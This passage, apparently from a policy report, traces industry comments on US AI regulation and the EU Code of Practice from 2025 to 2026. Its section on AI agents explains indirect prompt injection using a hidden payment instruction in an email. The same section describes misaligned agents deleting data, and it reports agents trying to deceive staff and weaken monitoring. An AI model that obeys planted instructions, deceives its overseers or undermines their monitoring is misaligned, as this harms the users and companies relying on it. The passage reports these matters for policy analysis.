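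The exclusion for misuse is much clearer, and harder to defend. Suppose two developers release similar models. One spends $20 million on safeguards against hacking and the other spends nothing, and a criminal uses the second developer's model to do $5 million of damage to a hospital. Under Google's rule, the second developer would owe the hospital nothing, so the first gains no legal advantage from its spending. Google did not suggest a rule that protected only developers who took reasonable precautions, though such a rule would meet its concern about paying for crimes it could not foresee.

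Lehane asked for "liability protections" for companies that took part in OpenAI's voluntary programme, and blamed "state-based liability regimes" for creating uncertainty. In the same letter, he wrote that developers should follow common-sense technical standards and be "held accountable when they don't". But under OpenAI's proposal, companies would receive protection for taking part, without having to pass any test. A safe harbour for companies that meet those standards would fit both his request for protection and his call for accountability.

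The investors were the most direct. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to "prohibit the harms and punish the bad actors", and argued that regulating the mathematics inside a model would not change whether someone who uses AI for fraud is liable. That is correct, but it does nothing to compensate victims. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, present the firm's proposals as a way to help startups, or "Little Tech", compete.

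Another investor, True Ventures, opposed making developers "financially responsible for downstream harms" because startups could not afford it. According to Carvão and colleagues, it also proposed a "SAFETY Act for AI" to limit liability, named after a law that protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology. One large judgment could indeed bankrupt a small firm, but insurance or a cap on damages for small companies would address that without also protecting Google.

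IBM asked for a clear division of duties between developers and deployers and for controls on the riskiest uses. Anthropic did not discuss liability, although it used only 10 of its 15 allotted pages and in 2023 had given NTIA detailed views on how to divide responsibility. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reviewed several of the platforms' comments and found "long wishlists of risks they do not want to be liable for".

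### Sorting the comments by machine

Two research groups used AI to analyse the whole docket. Carvão and colleagues first read 45 submissions closely, 34 of them from companies, investors and trade associations. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify all 10,068. The model discarded 485 comments as off-topic, vague or unserious, such as one that read "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" After correcting some results by hand, the researchers kept 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech (which included venture capital firms) and 9,318 from Civil Society.

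The model also assigned most comments two of six "worldviews". Accelerationists want speed and little regulation, responsible AI advocates want fairness and accountability, and open AI innovators want open models and data. Safety advocates worry about long-term and catastrophic risk, public interest advocates focus on rights and welfare, and national security hawks worry about rivals such as China. The researchers describe OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationist, and Microsoft and IBM as closer to responsible AI. They found safety advocacy "largely absent" among large companies, with Anthropic as the notable exception.

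Before the main run, the researchers compared Gemini's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of institution and about 85% of the time on worldview. This agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because both models could make the same mistake. The researchers also rewrote their instructions after the comparison, so the 85% figure applies to an earlier version of the method.

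The study's main weakness for a history of industry positions is how it sorted respondents. Its instructions for Gemini assigned every trade association to Civil Society, along with individuals, charities and large companies outside technology. The Chamber and BSA were therefore in the same category as the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and thousands of artists complaining about copyright. If the count of 755 organisations is right, and about 265 of them were technology companies or investors, the other 490 or so make up only about 5% of Civil Society. The results for that category mostly describe individuals and reveal almost nothing about the associations. The close reading avoids this problem by treating six associations separately, and it finds that they mostly agree with the established technology companies.

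Under the instructions, Gemini also had to label a comment "national security hawk" if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. The government had asked how to sustain American dominance, so a company's comment could get this label just for answering the question.

The study's quotations also need some care. It says Anthropic warned that the theft of a single model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic wrote that a theft could "significantly harm" it. It describes Anthropic as advocating mandatory evaluations but gives the condition only in a later sentence. It also says Amazon saw open models as a vulnerability, but the quotation it uses to support this is about using AI for cyber defence. The study's accounts of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are therefore more reliable on their general positions than on their exact words.

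IFP separated organisations' submissions from individuals', which makes its database more useful for this purpose. It extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 organisational submissions. Of these recommendations, 1,129 concerned infrastructure, 721 concerned security and 605 concerned evidence of risks, such as standard tests, incident reports and research on how models work. A recommendation could fall under more than one topic. Compared with other organisations, frontier developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

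That last finding fits OpenAI's letter better than Anthropic's, since Anthropic's first request was for the government to gather evidence about dangerous models. It may also depend on how IFP's software distinguished evidence of risks from security. But the Harvard study, which used a different method, also found that most large developers were not asking the government to do more to look for dangers.

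### What the plan gave them

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan has no legal force of its own, though the president signed three executive orders alongside it. The table compares the plan with what commenters requested, and relies mainly on IAPP's comparison, which covers comments from organisations.

| Request | Made by | In the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Preempt state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | No preemption. Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds |
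| Limit developers' liability | OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | No general protection. A review of Federal Trade Commission cases and orders |
| Help with voluntary testing | OpenAI, Google, Frontier Model Forum | More work for NIST on evaluation |
| Require tests if evidence shows critical risks | Anthropic | No such duty |
| Tighten export controls | Anthropic | A priority, but not as strict as Anthropic wanted |
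| Support open models | Meta, IBM | Yes |
| Speed up permits and power for data centres | OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic | Yes |
| Buy and use more AI in government | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, BSA | Yes |
| Protect training on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google | Nothing |
| Pass a national privacy law | Google | Nothing |

The industry had the most success with requests that required nothing of companies, such as more electricity, faster permits and more government customers. The administration also went about as far against state AI laws as it could without Congress. It told agencies to limit funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective, and asked the Federal Communications Commission whether state rules interfered with the commission's work. States could still regulate AI, but they risked losing some of their federal funding.

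On liability, the plan gave companies something slightly different from what they had asked for. It called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations, to make sure they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation", and for the commission to reconsider past orders and settlements. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) named Microsoft as one company that could benefit. But the commission enforces consumer protection and competition law on the government's behalf, so a change in its policy would not stop the woman in the refused-loan example, or the hospital, from suing under state law.

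Individuals were the largest group of commenters, and nearly all of them worried about copyright. The plan did not address the subject, though President Trump sided with the developers in his speech the day it was released. Many organisations, including some that otherwise supported the administration's approach, had asked for guardrails on high-risk uses. IAPP found none in the plan beyond some work for NIST. The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, a subject few of the organisations had raised.

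The Chamber and Anthropic had asked for rather different things, but the plan was broad enough that both claimed some success. Richards (2025) wrote for the Chamber that the plan reflected many of the core principles in the group's March submission. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* also welcomed the plan's support for infrastructure and safety testing, but said that strict export controls and transparency standards were still "crucial next steps".

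Their claims are weak evidence of influence. The president had committed to removing barriers to AI before the docket opened, and companies wrote their letters with that in mind, so some of the agreement probably came from companies following the White House. A new duty on developers would have been the clearest departure from the president's earlier statements, and only Anthropic had suggested one.

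The plan also told OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. OSTP (2025) opened that docket in September.

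## Since mid-2025: US dockets on deregulation, state law and AI agents

On September 26, 2025, OSTP opened the docket that the AI Action Plan had called for. OSTP asked which federal laws, regulations, guidance documents and procedures "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and accepted comments until October 27. It was particularly interested in rules that predate current AI, according to MeriTalk's *OSTP Wants Feedback on AI Regulations*. For instance, a rule that requires a person to inspect every part on an assembly line may exclude a camera that would work as well.

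OSTP asked which rules to remove, so a company worried about dangerous models would have had to go off topic to mention them. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a free-market advocacy group, kept to OSTP's question. It complained that "legacy rules can inadvertently hinder innovation" and could delay tools that would make government more efficient. The group speaks for activists, so its letter is weak evidence of what AI developers wanted. The Frontier Model Forum lists a September 2025 comment on a planned NIST testing standard and a March 2026 comment on AI agents, but none for the OSTP docket between them.

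### State laws at the FCC and the FTC

After Congress dropped the proposed moratorium on state AI rules in summer 2025, the administration turned to agencies that already had some power over state law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) went first, opening an inquiry in September 2025 into obstacles to building wired networks. It asked whether state AI laws were "prohibiting or effectively prohibiting" wireline telecommunications, as quoted in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. The wording follows the commission's power to override state laws that block telecommunications services.

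The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet and telecommunications companies, supported the FCC's inquiry into state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. In the Chamber's letter, Crenshaw (2025) treated the matter as one of connectivity and wrote that the Chamber "strongly supports" the FCC's effort to remove barriers to broadband. The Chamber had asked the Senate for a ten-year moratorium in June, so its aim had changed little, but it was now pursuing that aim through the FCC rather than Congress.

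That route was narrow. A telephone company may use AI to manage its network, but a state law on mortgage scoring does not stop it from offering telephone service. In December, 23 state attorneys general from both parties told the FCC that it had no authority to preempt state AI laws. In a filing posted by the California Attorney General's Office, they argued that if the FCC could preempt oversight of everything that involves AI, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief full of invented citations.

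President Trump had signed another executive order on December 11. It directed the FCC to look into a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state rules. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", as quoted by the Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights group.

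The FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, according to TechFreedom (2026). The idea behind the order has three steps:

1. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers.
2. A state law that makes a developer change an accurate output forces it to deceive them.
3. A company cannot obey both laws, so the federal one prevails.

The second step is the weak one. Suppose a credit model links living in one district to a higher default rate, and a state tells lenders to ignore where applicants live. The score may then predict defaults slightly less accurately, but nobody has lied to the applicant, and the lender can disclose what the score leaves out.

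Most of the industry had asked for preemption in 2025, but some objected to this version. Writing for The Digital Chamber, a trade association, Beaudet objected that the FTC's proposal treated bias mitigation as potentially deceptive. Beaudet argued that a model's outputs reflect its training data and its designers' choices, so it has no original, truthful output for a developer to suppress. The association's members already tested for and corrected bias, partly to comply with federal and state law. Beaudet gave the example of facial recognition, which developers have to fine-tune to work equally well on black and white faces.

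This objection is practical. The developer in the refused-loan example could make its model more accurate by correcting its errors about self-employed people's income, but under a broadly worded policy, its lawyers might still worry that somebody would call the change a distortion. Preemption helps a company only if the federal rule is easier to comply with than the state rules it displaces. The Lawyers' Committee also opposed the statement, mainly because it expected the policy to weaken civil rights protections.

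### How agents go wrong

The most informative docket of 2026 was about AI agents, which use a model to take actions towards a goal, such as booking travel or changing code. CCIA (2026) compared the model to a brain without a body, and the agent to a worker who uses that brain and a set of online tools. On January 8, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it, asked how to secure such systems. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), an overview from the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that the request drew more than 80 substantive comments.

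NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covered both attacks by outsiders and harm caused by models that no one has tampered with. Such a model might pursue the wrong objective, or follow its instructions literally in a way that defeats their purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls the second failure reward hacking. Companies could cite reward hacking as a research topic in 2016, but by 2026 they were selling products that might have the problem.

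The commenters worried most about indirect prompt injection, in which someone hijacks an AI agent by planting instructions in material it reads. For example, if an assistant can read a company's email and pay its bills, a criminal could send a message with hidden text telling it to pay an invoice to a new account. The model receives that text along with everything else it reads and may treat it as an order. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), whose member companies were already selling agents, called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness" of language models and one of the industry's biggest challenges.

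Training a model to refuse such orders does not solve the problem. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that two research organisations cited attacks that got past defences more than 90% of the time when attackers adapted to those defences. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and the Forum were among those who wanted at least one fixed control outside the model. In the email example, the payment system could reject any new account until a person had approved it, regardless of the model's output.

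Giving an agent more permissions than it needs makes every other failure worse. CCIA said, for example, that an agent whose job is to read reports should not be able to edit or delete them. TechNet (2026) warned that companies often give agents passwords and tool access more freely than a task requires, and then keep too few records to reconstruct what happened. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, described an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a person checking it.

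The third kind of failure does not require an attacker. TechNet described agents that do harm while staying within their permissions as "well-functioning but misaligned". It also expected many of the most harmful cases to consist of steps that each look reasonable but are dangerous together. An agent told to cut a hospital's storage costs might search for old files, find that nobody has opened the archive for a year, and delete it. The agent has permission for every step, so defences against intruders would not detect a problem.

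The Frontier Model Forum put less weight on this possibility. It listed "rogue action" first among its four concerns, but named prompt injection, which is an attack by an outsider, as a core cause. Its other three concerns were leaks of private data, tampering with models and careless configuration. It did not discuss an agent that copies itself or evades its developer, although two of its members, Anthropic and Google, had raised self-copying in earlier dockets. This omission means more than it normally would in a security docket because NIST had specifically mentioned misaligned objectives.

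CCIA was more dismissive, writing that recent headlines about AI consciousness overstated what agents could do, because "instead of having independent agency, these systems pattern-match". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had responded to fears of rogue AI in much the same way in 2016. Consciousness is irrelevant in both cases, because an agent can delete an archive without being conscious. CCIA did take the practical dangers seriously and wanted a person to confirm consequential or irreversible actions. But where an agent works too fast for that, CCIA would accept review afterwards, which is of limited use if the action can't be undone.

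### The tests they proposed

TechNet wanted evaluators to test whole systems rather than models alone. They would build a realistic copy of an office, with email, databases and payment tools, give the agent a task, and plant malicious messages in what it reads. The results would include how often the agent took a forbidden action and how long it took someone to notice. Agents with more freedom would face tougher tests, and developers would repeat the tests because a new tool or an updated model can bring back an old fault.

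Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, a standard that AI agents did not meet at the time. Small differences in reliability matter in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

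The Frontier Model Forum asked CAISI to develop rigorous ways to measure reliability and resistance to prompt injection. Google wanted benchmarks designed for agents. CCIA asked the government to support open-source testing tools so that small companies could use them, and warned that mandatory public disclosure might give attackers "a roadmap". That risk is a fair reason to send some results to an agency in confidence, but not to keep them from everyone outside the company.

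Almost everyone wanted the resulting guidance to be voluntary. Amazon, Microsoft and ITI were among many that asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of writing a new one. TechNet and CCIA both suggested that government define the results it wants and let companies decide how to achieve them, as aviation regulators have increasingly done. The comparison with aviation is of limited help because a regulator can judge results only if it can measure them reliably. CCIA wrote that methods for evaluating agents "are in their infancy", and TechNet called evaluation one of the least developed areas of agent security. Until better tests exist, a rule based on results would be hard to enforce.

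According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST in the docket that the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while using access someone gave it. Incident reports limited to break-ins would omit the deleted archive.

TechNet commented briefly on who should pay for such harm, although NIST had not asked. It wanted responsibility for an agent's transactions to depend on who controls each stage, much as Google had proposed in 2025. In the case of the forged invoice, responsibility could fall on the company that gave the agent access to its bank account, the developer whose model followed the instructions in the hidden text, or both. Wallsten and Oh Lam noted that NIST's guidance might help settle such cases anyway. They expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care, and insurers and government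 buyers to adopt it too. The voluntary guidance that a trade association asks for may therefore become closer to a duty. For example, if the standard recommended a separate approval for new payees and the company had not set one up, the company would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

CAISI published its own summary of the responses in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage companies from adopting agents. Commenters saw several roles for government, including providing guidance, standards and help with sharing information.

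### Testing by agreement

While that docket was under review, the government expanded its testing of frontier models through agreements with individual companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would take part in evaluations before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a change of direction, since many had expected CAISI to focus on speeding up AI. The agreements also resembled the voluntary federal testing that OpenAI and Google had requested in 2025.

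The administration later renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were reporting informally to a White House office in November, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. Companies that had asked for a single point of contact in government now had a tester closer to the president's political staff.

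In October, CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of their reach. Many companies had already called for limits on access in March, but the associations had barely considered protecting monitoring systems from agents. Also in October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring while working on internal coding tasks.

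The public had less chance to comment on the most important arrangement, the administration's framework for frontier models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and noted in mid-October that the government had not released it. Outsiders therefore could not comment on its terms. By contrast, OpenAI and Microsoft argued for licences in a public docket in 2023.

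### The debate over slowing down

By then company leaders were making public statements that no one had made in these dockets. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about existential risk, and Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. OpenAI made a pledge similar to Anthropic's and suspended training of its strongest models. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" early in the month, but on September 29 he and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes these measures as voluntary and adds that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

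An agreement among competitors to slow down could violate antitrust law, which generally prohibits them from agreeing to limit what they sell. Good motives are not usually a defence.

A binding federal rule would avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its rivals. US law also generally allows competitors to ask the government jointly for such a rule, so a comment docket would have been one of the legally safer places to ask for a slowdown.

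Anthropic did ask for a binding law in October, but privately, in a draft bill it circulated to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained a copy. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if that model created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

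This was firmer than Anthropic's position in 2025, when it suggested that developers should have to test their own systems if evidence showed critical risks. It revived the outside testing the company had supported in 2023. But the threshold for stopping a model was very high. The $5 million hospital attack in the earlier example would amount to half a percent of the damage required, and a court order would not compensate the hospital. The draft would also have preempted some state laws, including California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers. Anthropic had made no request about state law in its 2025 comment.

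Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under existing law. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the company would revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds.

Anthropic used its strongest language in a filing published on October 26 for its planned share offering, where it warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to list every danger it can think of, since investors may sue over a risk it failed to mention. Even so, someone who had read only Anthropic's recent comments to US agencies would not have expected the word "existential".

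As of early December 2026, the written comments did not reflect these statements. Industry filed its main comments on agents in March and those on the FTC's proposal in July, before the September debate. The agencies had asked about outdated rules, state law, accuracy and security, and did not invite views on the pace of development. Timing and the wording of the questions only partly explain the difference, however. In March, the trade associations responded to NIST's question about models that pursue the wrong objectives by asking for voluntary guidance. Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic thought the danger was serious enough to justify slowing their own work.

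That mismatch may become harder to maintain. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

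## Since 2024: European consultations on general-purpose models and delay

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties directly on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US reporting proposal of 2024. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

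The Act leaves the details to technical standards, which may take up to three years to write, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief from the European Policy Centre think tank. In the meantime, a developer can show that it complies by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice.

The European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opened the consultation on July 30, 2024, which drew almost 430 submissions. SIIA recommended model cards and warned that rigid transparency rules might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Independent experts then wrote the Code in four drafts. They received 354 written responses to the first draft and also met model developers in separate workshops. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the lobbying watchdog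 Corporate Europe Observatory, objected that other participants did not get this access. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees.

Companies also lobbied national governments. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in Germany's public lobbying register, shows that Microsoft sent the German economy ministry papers on the second and third drafts of the Code in February and April 2025. Google's entry on the Code lists six papers, one of which is 102 pages long. Microsoft's papers are short and specific, so readers can check its requests against the final text.

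### What the safety chapter requires

The Commission published the final Code on July 10, 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. The experts who wrote the safety chapter assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. In the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer has to complete four steps before releasing a model:

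1. **Identify the risks.** Every developer must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as major accidents or discrimination, and decide whether they are systemic.
2. **Analyse them.** The developer describes how each harm might come about, tests the model with the best available methods, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
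3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** It compares the results with levels of capability that it has defined in advance, allowing a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the process before going ahead.
4. **Report.** It sends the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report justifying its decision.

Suppose a developer defines two levels for cyberattacks. At the lower level a model makes a skilled hacker faster, and at the higher one it can carry out a whole attack alone. If a new model scores just below the higher level, the safety margin means the developer should not treat the result as a comfortable pass, since the tests may have underestimated the model.

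The developer chooses the levels and makes the decision itself, so the Code is not a licensing system. The AI Office might not see the full report until the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim report first. Torchio and Goodger argue that regulators could learn about a dangerous new ability too late, and they want developers to share interim reports before release.

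The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and developers of open-weight models may never learn this.

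The chapter requires every covered developer to assess the danger of loss of control, although companies had almost stopped mentioning it in US dockets by 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

### Outside evaluators

The first draft required developers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The second draft included access for outside evaluators after release. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft objected to giving these evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to models. It said developers normally gave access only to selected assessors, under strict security and confidentiality rules, and suggested relying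 partly on bug bounties, rewards for outsiders who find flaws.

The third draft, published in March 2025, drew opposing complaints about external assessment. The German think tank cep complained in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the drafters had severely restricted external audits. Microsoft thought the draft still demanded too much. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it asked the drafters to make external assessment optional, because the AI Act allows internal or external testing and qualified assessors were scarce. It proposed that the code encourage external assessment before release only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the developer lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and the developer could find a qualified assessor.

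Microsoft's legal argument was reasonable, since a voluntary code that explains a law should not add to it. Microsoft's condition about expertise is harder to defend, because developers would judge their own expertise, and overconfident developers would be the least likely to ask for help.

The final Code requires independent outside evaluation before release, with two exemptions. According to Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip the evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the Code's requirements, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. These exemptions resemble two of Microsoft's three conditions, but a large laboratory can't avoid outside evaluation by having experts on staff.

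Microsoft also failed to get the requirement for access after release removed. Developers must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to that version addresses a concern Anthropic raised with NTIA in 2023, that testers who see only a model's refusals may wrongly conclude that it is safe. Developers normally can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days.

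### The list of risks

The first draft listed six systemic risks. The second draft separated these from "additional risks for consideration", which included threats to infrastructure and fundamental rights. The third draft weakened the additional category further, calling these risks for "potential consideration".

Civil society groups and legislators objected. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that discrimination and privacy were missing from the main list, although the Act mentions both. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act complained that assessing some risks to rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

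Some companies thought the main list was too long. Microsoft wanted to move harmful manipulation off it, arguing that manipulation depends mostly on how someone builds a model into a product, and that the Act already bans manipulative systems. Developers can still test how persuasive a model is, although a chatbot with a persona and a memory of past conversations may manipulate people more effectively than the model alone. OpenAI had told NTIA in 2024 that it rated its own models for persuasion. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary from a company that hosts open models, also called two of the draft's risk categories problematic.

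The final Code kept manipulation on the list of risks that every developer must assess. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the removal of the hierarchy of risks, but part of it remains. Every developer must treat the four named risks as systemic, but must treat discrimination that way only if its own analysis finds the risk to be systemic. The drafters did strengthen the wording by requiring developers to take discrimination and privacy into account when they compile their list of risks.

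Microsoft had more success in reducing reporting requirements. The third draft would have required developers to submit forecasts of a model's capabilities and plans for managing its risks four weeks after first notifying the Commission about the model. Microsoft argued that this would often come before training had finished, when nobody could usefully describe the risks, and the drafters dropped the requirement. An early report would have been less accurate but would have given officials time to act before release. Microsoft also wanted to end reporting on near misses. Under the final Code, developers include near misses only as related evidence when they report an actual incident.

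It is hard to say how much of this developers' lobbying caused. The drafters also removed a section on protecting whistleblowers, but then recommended in a separate statement that the AI Office set up a channel for them. Torchio and Goodger report that the process became less transparent in its last months and that the US administration was also pressing for changes. They still considered the result an acceptable compromise.

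### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Google signed the AI code of practice with reservations, warning that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets "could chill European model development" (Stieffatre, *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice*). xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk but rejected the others, calling the rest of the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and its copyright provisions an overreach. These positions suggest that the dangers of AI were not the main point of disagreement.

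Meta refused to sign the EU AI Code of Practice. According to a news report, *Google confirms it will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Meta thought the Code could restrict frontier model development too much. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

The Commission promised companies that signed the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Torchio and Goodger report that the AI Office offered them a one-year grace period and more leniency on fines. A signature is therefore weaker evidence of a company's views than a voluntary request for the same duties would be. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) found the final Code simpler than the early drafts but complained that its testing duties were extensive and vague.

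### The campaign for delay

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission in an open letter to pause the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Mistral nevertheless signed the Code that summer.

The argument for delay was much stronger for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models, whose developers already had the Code. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, for instance, and companies were waiting for technical standards on how to measure accuracy. EAIF (2025), the group of national AI associations that had criticised the Act's definition of AI in 2021, said the standards were unlikely to be ready in time.

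That autumn, the Commission called for evidence on a "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. One response in the German register, *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by at least 24 months. It also proposed moving the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, into the laws that already cover those products. Bitkom had proposed the same change for products in *AI Act Simplification* (2025) that June.

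In November the Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties once standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they were late. Under this plan, a company could not have known in advance how long it had to prepare. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that businesses say they need at least 12 months to comply with a single standard. The industry federation BDI asked for a fixed start date instead. In its *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), Bitkom asked legislators to vote on the delay separately from the rest of the package, so that the delay would pass before the original deadline of August 2, 2026.

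They nearly missed that deadline. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026), talks between the EU institutions failed on April 28, and negotiators reached a deal on May 6. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and took effect three days later. The table shows the new timetable, using dates from Gibson Dunn, the Maltese data protection authority's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body concerned with safety standards.

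| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement against new general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Most listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Industry got fixed dates, though the delays were 16 and 12 months rather than 24. It also got a small part of what it wanted on products, since the requirements for machinery will move to the EU's machinery law. The main high-risk duties did not become much lighter. The legal scholar Raposo, who considers them excessive, wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU had only bought itself time. The Omnibus also added some regulation, including new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office,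 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The delay mainly affects ordinary harms. If the bank in the refused-loan example turns the woman down in early 2027, neither the bank nor the developer will yet have to meet the Act's testing and documentation duties for high-risk systems. The duties on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control kept their original dates, and the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

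### Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

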